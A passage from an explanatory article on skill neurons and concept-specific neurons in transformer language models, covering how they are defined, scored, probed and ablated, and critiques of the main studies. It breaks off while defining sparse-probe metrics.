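# Skill neurons and concept-specific neurons in language models

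## What a neuron is, and what "skill" and "concept" mean here

Skill neurons and concept-specific neurons are hidden units that researchers have identified in language models, programs that produce text by predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) belongs in a given place. A skill neuron is usually described as responding to the task in a prompt, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, and a concept-specific neuron as responding to something in the text itself, such as the French language or a plural noun. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024), an overview of interpretability research, discusses both types together. However, the neurons were identified in separate studies that used different models, inputs and selection rules, so whether they form two distinct groups is an open question. The answer depends a good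 deal on what counts as "responding to a task".

### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries each token through a stack of layers as a list of numbers, the hidden state. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately and holds about two-thirds of the model's learned numbers. Neurons belong to the feed-forward part. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, the paper that gave skill neurons their name, define it by a formula that splits into two steps:

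a = f(xKᵀ + b₁)

output = aV + b₂

The hidden state of one token is x. Training sets the weights in K and V and the constants b₁ and b₂. The activation function f acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of a is one neuron's activation at that token. Neuron i has its own input weights (row i of K), constant, and output weights (row i of V).

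In a toy example, a neuron has input weights (1, 0.5, 0), constant 0.5 and output weights (0, 0.3, −1). If the hidden state is x = (2, −1, 1), the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, and adding the constant gives 2. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is 2 and the neuron adds 2 × (0, 0.3, −1) = (0, 0.6, −2) to the layer's output. At another token, where x = (−2, 1, 1), the weighted sum plus the constant is −1. ReLU turns that into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

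More recent models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use a gated version, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as a product of two readings of the same hidden state:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Gemma uses GeLU, a very similar curve. Suppose the gate weights are (1, 0, 0) and the other input weights are (0.5, 1, 1.5). With x = (2, −1, 1), the gate reading is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. The second reading is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, and the activation is the product, about 2.64. If the last entry of x changes from 1 to −1, the gate reading stays at 2, but the second reading becomes −1.5 and the activation becomes about −2.64, so the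 neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them.

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron whose gate weights detect that a verb is due next, while its other input weights detect the word "review". The neuron is strongly active only when a verb is due, and the sign of its activation depends on whether the hidden state points towards "review" or away from it. This complicates selecting neurons by their activations. In a gated neuron, a large negative activation is as strong a response as a large positive one, but a rule that counts only values above zero misses it.

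### Why a single neuron might mean anything

A model could spread every property over the whole layer instead of keeping one recognisable property per neuron. It still makes sense to look at single neurons because the activation function acts on each one separately.

Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). Now rotate the original pair by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0), apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back. The result is (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). ReLU therefore distinguishes the neurons' axes from arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The hidden state has no privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that one can rotate such a representation, rotate the weights around it to match, and get an identical model.

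Researchers have tested this expectation. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The rotated units matched fewer recognisable concepts than the original ones, whereas they should have matched about as many if such concepts lay along most directions. By contrast, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that in image networks without an activation function at the point of measurement, rotation left the number of matched concepts about the same in one case and raised it in another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that would make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they chose among neuron activations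 than when they chose among the entries of the layer's output, where V has already mixed the neurons together.

None of this guarantees that a neuron has a clear meaning. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the choice of axes matters, but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one set. Many neurons also respond to a mixture of things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature" for a property of the input that most people would recognise, and calls a neuron polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features. Its examples include neurons that activate on unrelated short word sequences. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of shared neurons.

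Wang and colleagues point out that several studies use "neuron" for one entry of the hidden state. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) applies the term to units from any component, including attention heads. "Hidden-state dimension" is the clearer name for an entry of the hidden state, since the argument from the activation function does not apply to it.

### Four things a neuron might track

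A neuron tracks something if its activation rises or falls with it. For example, the one-line French review "Je ne me suis pas ennuyé" ("I was not bored") could appear in two prompts, one for translating it into English and the other for classifying it as positive or negative. A neuron that is active on the second prompt might track the task (judging sentiment) or the correct answer within that task, with a high activation for "positive" and a low one for "negative". It might also track the kind of text (French prose) or a property of one phrase, such as the negation in "ne … pas". Distinguishing these possibilities takes more than one prompt, and four are enough.

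| Prompt | Tracks the task (judging sentiment) | Tracks the answer "positive" | Tracks French text | Tracks negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "Je ne me suis pas ennuyé" | low | no such answer is due | high | high at "ne … pas" |
| Judge "Je ne me suis pas ennuyé" | high | high | high | high at "ne … pas" |
| Judge "Je me suis ennuyé" ("I was bored") | high | low | high | low |
| Judge "I enjoyed every minute" | high | high | low | low |

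A neuron may respond to a favourable tone whether or not the prompt asks about it. If every prompt asks for sentiment, the tone always matches the correct answer, so more data cannot show which of the two the neuron tracks. Asking the model to translate favourable text separates them. If activation stays high during translation, the neuron tracks a property of the text that is also the answer to the sentiment question.

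Other pairs are easy to confuse because of how the data is prepared. Gurnee and colleagues train probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a model's activations, and they warn about averaging activations over a whole passage. After averaging, a neuron that fires only on French nouns looks the same as one that fires on all French text. The comparison text also matters. In their example, a probe for politicians trained on politicians' names and random words may find a neuron for people in general. If it is trained on politicians' names and other people's names, it may find one for anything political.

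Even a neuron that fires on one word may be responding to the word itself rather than its grammatical role. To find neurons for the Python "for" loop, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes each neuron's average activation on "for" where it opens a loop and subtracts its average on "for" in comments, strings and other constructions. Wilam then divides the difference, which is the response to the role, by the neuron's usual spread in activation. A score of 2 therefore means the response is two spreads larger than the token alone produces.

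Task and text are harder to separate, because people usually ask for different things about different texts. The cleanest way to separate them is to keep the text fixed and change the instruction. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether a small graph had an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asked whether the path through B existed and the other asked whether the direct arrow did, so the same facts could require opposite answers. In all five models, changing the instruction altered how strongly the same components influenced later ones. However, the components studied were attention heads and one point in the hidden state, so the result does not show whether the same is true of neurons.

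The closest result for neurons comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied six models that split the feed-forward layer into many smaller networks and send each token through only a few of them. Within the same subject or language, they picked the neurons that contributed most on multiple-choice questions and those that contributed most on open-ended generation. The two sets overlapped by 35% on average. Sets from two samples in the same format overlapped by 67% for multiple choice and 61% for generation. Something besides subject matter evidently affects which neurons contribute most. It may be the task, but multiple-choice questions also differ from open-ended prompts as text, and the comparison does not rule out that explanation.

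### What the labels cover

Published terms do not match these distinctions. The *Primer* describes skill neurons as ones whose activations are "correlated with the task of the input prompt" and cites Wang and colleagues, who measure something narrower. They take one task at a time and look for neurons whose activation separates inputs with different labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, so the neurons they find track the answer. A neuron whose activation was equally high on every sentiment prompt and low on every translation prompt would track the task perfectly but score no better than chance on their measure.

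Later papers have broadened the term further. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for locating "task-specific" neurons. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) keeps the name "skill neuron" but selects neurons by the estimated effect of a change in activation on output token probabilities, and ties them to general language skills such as sentiment classification. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) sorts neurons by semantic, knowledge and task functions, and takes its notion of a task function from Wang and colleagues.

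"Concept" is used no more consistently. The *Primer* calls a neuron concept-specific if its response can predict that a concept is present, and its examples are Python code, French and German, which are all kinds of text. The 2021 survey loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, which fits negation much better than French. A neuron for Python and a neuron for plural nouns can therefore have the same label, even though the Python neuron stays active across most of a file and the plural neuron responds at single words.

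A neuron that tells Python from French is also easy to mistake for a task neuron, since people ask models to write code and translate French. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 instructions in six categories, including code, mathematics, classification and summarization. For each instruction, they kept the neurons that were most often active. Instructions in the same category shared many of these neurons, and code and mathematics were among the clearest cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to the core of an instruction, with little influence from its wording. But coding and mathematical instructions are full of vocabulary from their subjects, so neurons that respond to those kinds of text would produce the same pattern. The dataset balances human-written and AI-generated instructions, which controls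 for the source of the wording but not for its subject.

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It aims to run models on small devices by loading only the neurons that a job requires, and it defines task-specific neurons as the ones most active on datasets for question answering, summarization or translation. One summarization dataset consists of news articles, and one translation dataset consists of German sentences, so a neuron that responds to German would qualify as a translation neuron. That may do no harm when saving memory on a device that will only translate German, but it is weak evidence that the neuron responds to the task. Neither study gives a model the same text with two different instructions, as the French review example does.

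All these labels are based on activations, and an activation can predict something that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model uses a neuron's activation, researchers ablate the neuron, which means they replace its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see how the output changes. The toy ReLU neuron with activation 2 contributed (0, 0.6, −2). Setting its activation to zero removes that contribution. If its average activation is 0.5, setting it to the average leaves a contribution of (0, 0.15, −0.5). Arora and colleagues use the average in their main experiments because zero can push a model into states that it would not reach on ordinary text. A neuron's activation may perfectly predict that a passage is in French even though ablating the neuron doesn't change the output, for instance because other neurons carry the same information.

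## Single neurons that predict the answer to a task

To find skill neurons, Wang and colleagues measured how accurately a single neuron's activation predicts the correct answer to a task. On six of their seven tasks, the best one or two neurons predicted the answer about as accurately as the whole model. Calling this a skill also assumes that the model uses these neurons and that their activations depend on what the prompt asks rather than on the text alone.

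### Scoring a neuron

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters that fills in a masked word in a text. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Wang and colleagues used prompt tuning rather than written instructions. Prompt tuning adds a soft prompt (a set of trained vectors) to the input and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. Their soft prompt had 127 vectors, each occupying its own position in the input, like a word. Training adjusted the vectors until the model filled the mask with the right label, such as "Positive" or "Negative".

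Attention lets every position in RoBERTa draw on every other. The hidden state at a soft-prompt position therefore carries information about the review, even though the vector placed there is the same for every review. The score uses a neuron's activations at these positions and ignores its activations on the words of the review. For neuron n and position p:

baseline(n, p) = average activation over the training examples

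Acc(n, p) = share of held-out examples where "above baseline" matches "label is positive"

Pred(n, p) = max(Acc(n, p), 1 − Acc(n, p))

Pred(n) = average over five training runs of the highest Pred(n, p) in each run

Suppose the baseline at one position is 0.5 and there are ten held-out reviews. The neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on the five positive reviews, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the five negative ones. It is above baseline on one positive review and four negative ones. Predicting "positive" whenever the activation is above baseline gets two reviews right, so the accuracy is 0.2. Predicting the opposite gets eight right, so the predictivity is 0.8, since a neuron that is reliably low on positive reviews is as informative as one that is reliably high. If the best positions in the five runs score 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the neuron's overall predictivity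 is 0.8.

The formula picks the better reading separately in each run, so a neuron can score well even if "above baseline" means "positive" under one soft prompt and "negative" under the next. Taking the best of 127 positions also raises every score, but only slightly. SST-2, one of the sentiment datasets, has 13,470 held-out reviews. On a set that large, a neuron whose predictions were random would score within about one percentage point of 50% roughly 99 times in 100, so luck cannot produce a score of 90%.

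For tasks with three labels, Wang and colleagues split each task into two yes-or-no questions, took the best neuron for each question, and trained a small classifier on the two activations.

### The scores on RoBERTa

The table gives accuracies in percent. The first two score columns are controls that use random vectors instead of a trained soft prompt, one with an untrained copy of RoBERTa and the other with the pretrained model.

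| Task | What the answer depends on | Best neurons, untrained model | Best neurons, random prompt | Best neurons, tuned prompt | Whole model, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | tone of a sentence about a film | 52.8 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | tone of a film review | 58.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| TweetEval | positive, negative or neutral tweet | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 32.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
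| QNLI | whether a text contains the answer to a question | 54.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| AG News | business or sports | 62.7 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| DBpedia | company or athlete | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Wang and colleagues describe the neurons' performance as comparable to prompt tuning on all seven tasks. This overstates the result on TweetEval, where two neurons reach 56.0% and the whole model reaches 70.0%. The untrained model scored 48.3% in all five runs, as would happen if the classifier always chose the most common label. The two neurons' gain over that baseline is about a third of the whole model's. The two topic tasks are easier than their names suggest, because the experiment kept only two of the four topics in AG News and two of the fourteen in DBpedia.

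The controls tested where skill neurons come from. Neurons in the untrained model do little better than chance on SST-2, whereas the pre-trained model has a neuron that reaches 78.1% before any prompt tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training most likely creates these neurons and that prompt tuning makes them easier to see. As further evidence, they report that the neurons they found with soft prompts also mattered in models adapted in two other ways, by training small extra layers or by training only the bias terms.

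### Whether the model uses them

To test whether RoBERTa depends on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations of more and more neurons, either starting with the most predictive or in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the most predictive neurons. Neurons ranked on related tasks had a similar effect. Adding noise to the most predictive neurons for SST-2 or IMDB lowered accuracy on TweetEval more than adding it to random neurons did.

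So the predictive neurons matter as a group, but the test disturbs many at once and cannot show that the single neuron that scored 91.6% on SST-2 does anything important by itself. A pruning experiment suggests that many neurons contribute to the task. Wang and colleagues kept the top 2% of neurons active in the upper nine layers, about 550 neurons, and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. Prompt tuning on this reduced model scored 69.0% on TweetEval, one point below the full model and thirteen above the two best neurons. They give no score for a random 2%, so it is hard to tell how much choosing neurons by predictivity helped.

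In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that selective neurons were no more important to a network than unselective ones. An appendix to the skill-neuron paper attributes its different result to how selectivity is measured. Wang and colleagues found that disturbing RoBERTa's top-ranked neurons did more harm than disturbing random ones when they ranked the neurons by predictivity, but not when they used the earlier "selectivity index".

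A neuron's selectivity index and its predictivity can differ widely. The selectivity index takes the neuron's highest average activation for any class, subtracts its average for the other classes, and divides by the sum of the two. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 3% of positive reviews and 0 on all other reviews. Its averages are 0.03 and 0, so its index is 1, the maximum. But it separates very few reviews from the rest, and with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews its predictivity is only 51.5%. A ranking with many such neurons at the top would pick out neurons that rarely affect an answer. Whether selective neurons matter more therefore depends on how selectivity is defined, and the noise test supports the claim only for predictivity.

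### Skill, keyword or concept

Wang and colleagues use word lists to argue that neurons don't predict sentiment labels by responding to words like "dreadful". For the top neuron on each task, they listed the words whose input vectors were most and least similar to the neuron's weights, and the words that gave the highest and lowest average activations. They judge that the words listed for SST-2, a sentiment task, convey no sentiment.

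However, the ten words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a critic might use to describe a bad film. The ten with the lowest average activations include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". The words at the other end are mostly fragments with no obvious tone. Lists of ten words are too short to prove that the neuron detects keywords, but they are poor evidence that it doesn't.

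Another of their comparisons is better evidence that the skill neurons don't simply detect unfavourable words. On IMDB, they scored neurons by their average or maximum activation over the words of the review, as earlier studies had done, and found hardly any that predicted the label well. If the skill neurons were only detecting unfavourable words, their activations on those words should have predicted the label better.

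Neither test rules out a neuron that responds to sentiment as a concept. Such a neuron could respond to the overall tone of a review rather than to any particular word, and could handle phrases like "not bad", once attention has gathered that information at one position. Models probably represent tone in a form that a neuron could detect. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier work that identified a single sentiment direction in the hidden state and showed by intervention that it affects what a model does. A direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, which is also what a neuron's input weights compute. Any neuron whose weights lie close to the sentiment direction will therefore predict sentiment, whatever the prompt asks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) infers the existence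 of such a direction from a sentiment neuron that researchers found in 2017.

The random-prompt scores also favour the concept reading, although Wang and colleagues use them only to argue about where the neurons come from. Random vectors specify no task, so a neuron that still separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones is responding to the text. On the topic tasks, the best neurons under a random prompt achieve at least 94% of the gain over chance achieved by the best neurons under a tuned prompt. The share is about two-thirds on SST-2, about half on QNLI and about one-sixth on MNLI.

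That order makes sense. A story about football is about football whatever the instruction, but contradiction is a relation between two sentences, and a model is less likely to compute it unless the prompt requires it. The MNLI neurons are therefore the most likely to depend on the task, and the topic neurons are the least likely. The comparison is rough, because the best neuron under a random prompt may not be the best under a tuned prompt, and tuning may simply help more with harder problems.

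Wang and colleagues offer two further arguments that the neurons encode skills. The first is that similar tasks have similar neurons. They ranked all neurons by predictivity on each task and found that the rankings agreed more closely within a type of task than between types, especially in the upper layers. But tasks of the same type also have similar content. SST-2, IMDB and TweetEval all contain opinions. The two labels kept from AG News, business and sports, match the two kept from DBpedia, company and athlete. Wang and colleagues chose matching labels because they reasoned that recognising different topics takes different skills. If recognising sports writing counts as a skill, a "skill neuron" for it is hard to tell apart from a context neuron, which stays active across one kind of text.

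A neuron might also predict the label because it helps to produce the word "Positive". To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random ones and tuned new prompts. Across five random choices, the predictivity rankings had an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical order. This is good evidence that the rankings do not depend on particular output words, although a correlation over thousands of neurons could stay high even if the top few changed. The test does not show whether the neurons track the answer or the tone of the review. Separating the two would require tasks with different questions about the same texts, and the seven tasks include no such pair.

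### Changing the wording but not the answer

Another way to find out what a neuron tracks is to reword the input without changing the correct answer. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, did this with adversarial examples, which contain typos, synonyms, paraphrases or distracting additions that cause models to make mistakes. They studied RoBERTa-base again, along with T5-base, a 223-million-parameter model that reads text with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes its answer with another. In T5, they studied only the encoder.

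The original findings held up on ordinary data. Both models had a small number of highly predictive neurons, mostly in the upper layers. RoBERTa's best neurons were about as accurate as the full model, and T5's were equally accurate or slightly worse. Ackermann and Ohmer set between 1% and 15% of the most predictive neurons to zero, and accuracy dropped much further than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. They zeroed neurons rather than adding noise because T5's activations are far larger than RoBERTa's, so noise of a fixed size would have disturbed the two models to different degrees.

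On the adversarial version of QNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 45.1%, and T5's from 92.4% to 60.1%. Ackermann and Ohmer also compared the ranking of neurons on each ordinary dataset with the ranking on its adversarial version. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 for T5, but between −0.01 and 0.07 for RoBERTa. Knowing which of RoBERTa's neurons predict the answer on ordinary text was therefore almost no help in finding those that predict it on the altered text.

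This counts somewhat against the idea that RoBERTa's skill neurons detect the correct answer. It fits better with the idea that they respond to cues that usually accompany the answer and that the alterations disrupt. The evidence from T5 is more favourable, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The adversarial examples were developed against models like RoBERTa, so T5 faced an easier test. Many of T5's neurons are also inactive most of the time, which puts them at the bottom of every ranking and raises the correlations, though the difference between the models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for the generally higher values in T5.

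They then zeroed the neurons they had found on ordinary data and tested the models on adversarial data. T5's accuracy fell by more than it did when they zeroed random neurons, so T5 seems to use some of the same neurons for both kinds of data. RoBERTa's accuracy did not, but it was already below chance and could not fall much further.

On adversarial data, nearly all neurons had higher predictivity than the models had accuracy. This is partly because predictivity uses the best of the soft prompt's 100 positions and reverses predictions that are worse than chance, so it cannot fall below 50%. But even without the reversal, the most predictive neurons outperformed the model. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that some of these neurons carry information that the model does not rely on when it answers.

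### Effects on the answer instead of activations

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* defines skill neurons as those whose effect on the output correlates with the right answer. To measure such effects, the paper changed one neuron's activation in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct next token. For changes of up to 2 in either direction, the probability changed almost linearly with the activation for more than 90% of sampled neurons in six models, and for 65% in the seventh. The slope of that line is the neuron's empirical gradient. If raising an activation by 1 raises the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.002, the gradient for "Tokyo" on that prompt is 0.002. Measuring each slope separately is slow, so the paper estimates them from the gradients that ordinary training software computes, reversing the sign where a neuron's activation is negative.

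The simplest methods turn gradients into predictions by counting each selected neuron as one vote. If a neuron's gradient is usually higher for the correct answer than for the wrong ones, its vote on a new question goes to the answer with the highest gradient. The answer with the most votes becomes the prediction. The paper tests this on 22 multiple-choice tasks, including grammar, sentiment, factual knowledge and language identification. Most tasks needed no more than 256 neurons for the best result. Language identification needed eight or fewer, while tasks about facts generally needed more than 500.

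Activations were competitive with gradients in a comparison on six of these tasks. With Llama 2 7B, a classifier that used activations as Wang and colleagues did scored 84.9% on news topics, against 70.2% for gradients. Gradients were ahead on common-sense questions, by 63.9% to 61.3%, and the paper suggests that gradients capture complex knowledge better. That advantage is small, though, and with Qwen2.5 7B, activations were slightly better on both common-sense and factual questions.

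The same comparison includes a case where a model had information that it did not put into its answer. Asked whether two sentences were paraphrases, Llama 2 7B gave the higher probability to the right answer 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier using the activations of its neurons predicted the right answer 82.5% of the time. Anyone who inferred from those neurons that the model could recognise paraphrases would have to explain why its answers were so poor. The reason may be that the prompt was not trained to draw out the answer, whereas the classifier learned from labelled examples.

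Changing the label words had a different effect in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* than in the 2022 experiments. On the paraphrase task, the neurons it selected worked almost equally well when the instructions or worked examples changed, but much less well when the answer tokens did. This is consistent with the earlier correlation of 0.87, because an activation at a soft-prompt position is not tied as directly to the output word as a gradient is. A gradient measures a neuron's effect on the probability of a particular token, so changing the token changes what is measured.

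The strongest evidence against a special group of neurons is that many different groups can predict the answer. The paper ranked all 352,256 neurons in Llama 2 7B and built classifiers from successive groups of 64, working down the list. Accuracy declined only gradually, with no clear cutoff between skill neurons and the rest, and even the lowest-ranked group did better than random guessing.

Research on hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers, has run into a similar problem. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict whether its answer would be a hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, list skill neurons as an earlier claim of the same kind and propose a set of checks for all such claims. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has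 348,160 neurons, and found that as few as four to ten could predict hallucinations better than chance. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron the search had left out. When they reran the search on resampled data, the overlap between the selected sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was only 0.45 to 0.69.

Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in another, which was statistically significant but small. They accept that the neurons predict hallucinations and have some influence on them, but reject the claim that the behaviour resides in these particular neurons. Their search method tends to pick one neuron from a group of similar ones, whereas predictivity is calculated for each neuron separately and would rank the whole group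 highly. With either method, a high score for one neuron is not evidence that others couldn't take its place.

### Predicting something other than the answer

Predictivity needs a task with a short list of labels, a restriction that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. They train a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Qwen 1.5 1.8B and place it after the instruction, because each position in this model can use information only from earlier ones. They then choose any number they can calculate for each example, such as 1 for one kind of question and 0 for another, and look for neurons whose activations on the soft prompt correlate with it. The method is close to the 2022 one when the number is the correct label.

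The method can also find neurons whose activity correlates with the type of example instead of the right answer. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs that called for either spatial reasoning or metaphor. The ten best neurons each had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the type of pair. Zhao and colleagues interpret these as neurons for the two skills. But a question about whether a ball is to the right of a box has a different vocabulary from a metaphor, so a neuron that responds to words for objects and positions would also correlate with the type of pair.

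Their second experiment uses a more uniform task, with sentence pairs from a dataset that tests whether models take shortcuts when judging if one sentence follows from another. One such shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguished pairs designed around this shortcut from pairs designed around others. The correlations were much weaker, with a threshold of 0.43 for the top ten neurons. These neurons still track a property of the sentence pairs, and the experiment does not establish whether the model takes the shortcut.

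The arithmetic experiment is more interesting because nobody had labelled the examples in advance. Zhao and colleagues found the neuron whose activation correlated best with the model's loss on multiple-choice questions, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. They then read the ten questions on which the neuron's activation was lowest. All ten were multiplications that one could answer from the last digit. For example, 56,510 times 52,373 must end in 0, since 0 times 3 is 0, and the only choice that did was 2,959,598,230. When they sorted the rest of the questions by whether this trick worked, the neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups.

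The neuron therefore tracks something that its discoverers had not thought to look for, which is an advantage over methods that begin with a label. Zhao and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave causes to future work, so it is still unclear whether the model multiplies by looking at last digits. Questions with this property may be easier for some other reason, and the neuron may respond to that. One test would be to change the wrong choices so that they all end in the same digit as the right one. If accuracy fell, the model was using the shortcut, and ablating the neuron on the original questions would then show whether the neuron contributed to it.

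## Probes that find the few neurons marking a property of the text

Wang and colleagues' predictivity score is a very simple probe that uses one neuron. The same idea works for labels unrelated to a task, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a passage is in French. Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, trains a classifier to recognise such a property from only a few neurons. It developed from earlier attempts to find grammatical information in single entries of the hidden state, and from criticism of those attempts.

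### Grammar in single dimensions

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of translation models and language models. They call each dimension of a hidden state a neuron. The classifier multiplies every dimension by a weight and adds up the results. They ranked the dimensions by the size of these weights, reasoning that a dimension with a large weight carries information about the label.

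To check the ranking, they set most of the dimensions to zero. For English words in a translation model, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time with all dimensions, 69.8% with only the top tenth and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth, so the ranking was informative. However, a new classifier trained on the bottom tenth alone reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for one trained on the top tenth. Information about parts of speech was therefore spread across the hidden state, though unevenly.

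Giving every word its most common tag, without any neural network, is 91.6% accurate on the same English data. Much of the classifier's accuracy could therefore come from information in the hidden state about the word's identity rather than its grammatical role in the sentence.

The number of dimensions needed varied by category, from a couple for months of the year to dozens for nouns and verbs. The ten strongest words for one dimension were nine names of months and "presidential", making it an early example of a unit that nearly fits a human category.

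In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four models, three of them transformers. They also call each hidden-state dimension a "neuron." For BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, they joined the hidden states of all layers into one list of 9,984 dimensions. About 400 of these predicted parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the full list. Predicting each word's syntactic role took about 1,500 dimensions.

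The ranking was also less useful for syntax. When Durrani and colleagues kept the top fifth of BERT's dimensions and set the rest to zero, the classifier got 75.1% of syntactic roles right. Keeping a random fifth worked nearly as well, with 71.1% right. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90.2% with the top fifth and 28.5% with a random fifth.

The classifier was tested for memorisation by training it to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which it could learn only by heart. It got about 82% of the tags right using all 9,984 dimensions of BERT, and 64% using the best 400. Restricting the input makes memorising harder, but the classifier can still memorise a lot from a few hundred dimensions.

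### Good probes, poor rankings and unused information

A probe's accuracy depends on which neurons it receives and on how well it uses them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that researchers were judging each ranking of neurons with the same probe that had produced it, so a good probe could be accurate even when its ranking was poor.

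They demonstrated this on a multilingual BERT model, with attributes such as gender, number and tense in nine languages. They used a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the values of each dimension follow a bell curve. Each probe received both probes' rankings of the dimensions, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe memorised words in some cases, and in others it failed even with well-chosen dimensions because their values did not follow a bell curve.

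Antverg and Belinkov's other objection was that a model may encode information without using it. They tested this by shifting the top-ranked dimensions of a word's representation towards the average for a different value, for example from masculine to feminine. If the model uses those dimensions for gender, its prediction should become the same word in the other gender. Shifting 50 of the 768 dimensions in an early layer changed the prediction in this way for 37% of Spanish words.

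The best dimensions for a probe were often not the best ones to shift. The Gaussian probe was generally more accurate than the linear probe, but its ranking worked worst for changing predictions. The most effective ranking usually came from a much simpler method that uses no probe and compares each dimension's average across labels. For grammatical number in Spanish in the last layer, shifting its top-ranked dimensions produced the intended change 40% of the time, against 23% for the linear probe's ranking and 16% for the Gaussian probe's.

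In the same experiments, ablating the 50 dimensions for Spanish gender by setting them to zero never changed a word's gender and caused errors in only 1% of predictions, although shifting those dimensions had a large effect. A model may therefore still be using a unit even if ablating it has no effect.

### Limiting the probe to k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k weights that are not zero. With k = 2, it computes

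score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + c

and predicts that the feature is present if the score is above zero. Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons, and training sets the weights and the constant c. Gurnee and colleagues apply such probes to the feed-forward layer, so "neuron" has its usual meaning again.

They grade a probe by its precision, its recall and a combination of the two:

precision = share of the tokens it flags that have the feature

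recall = share of the tokens with the feature that it flags

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

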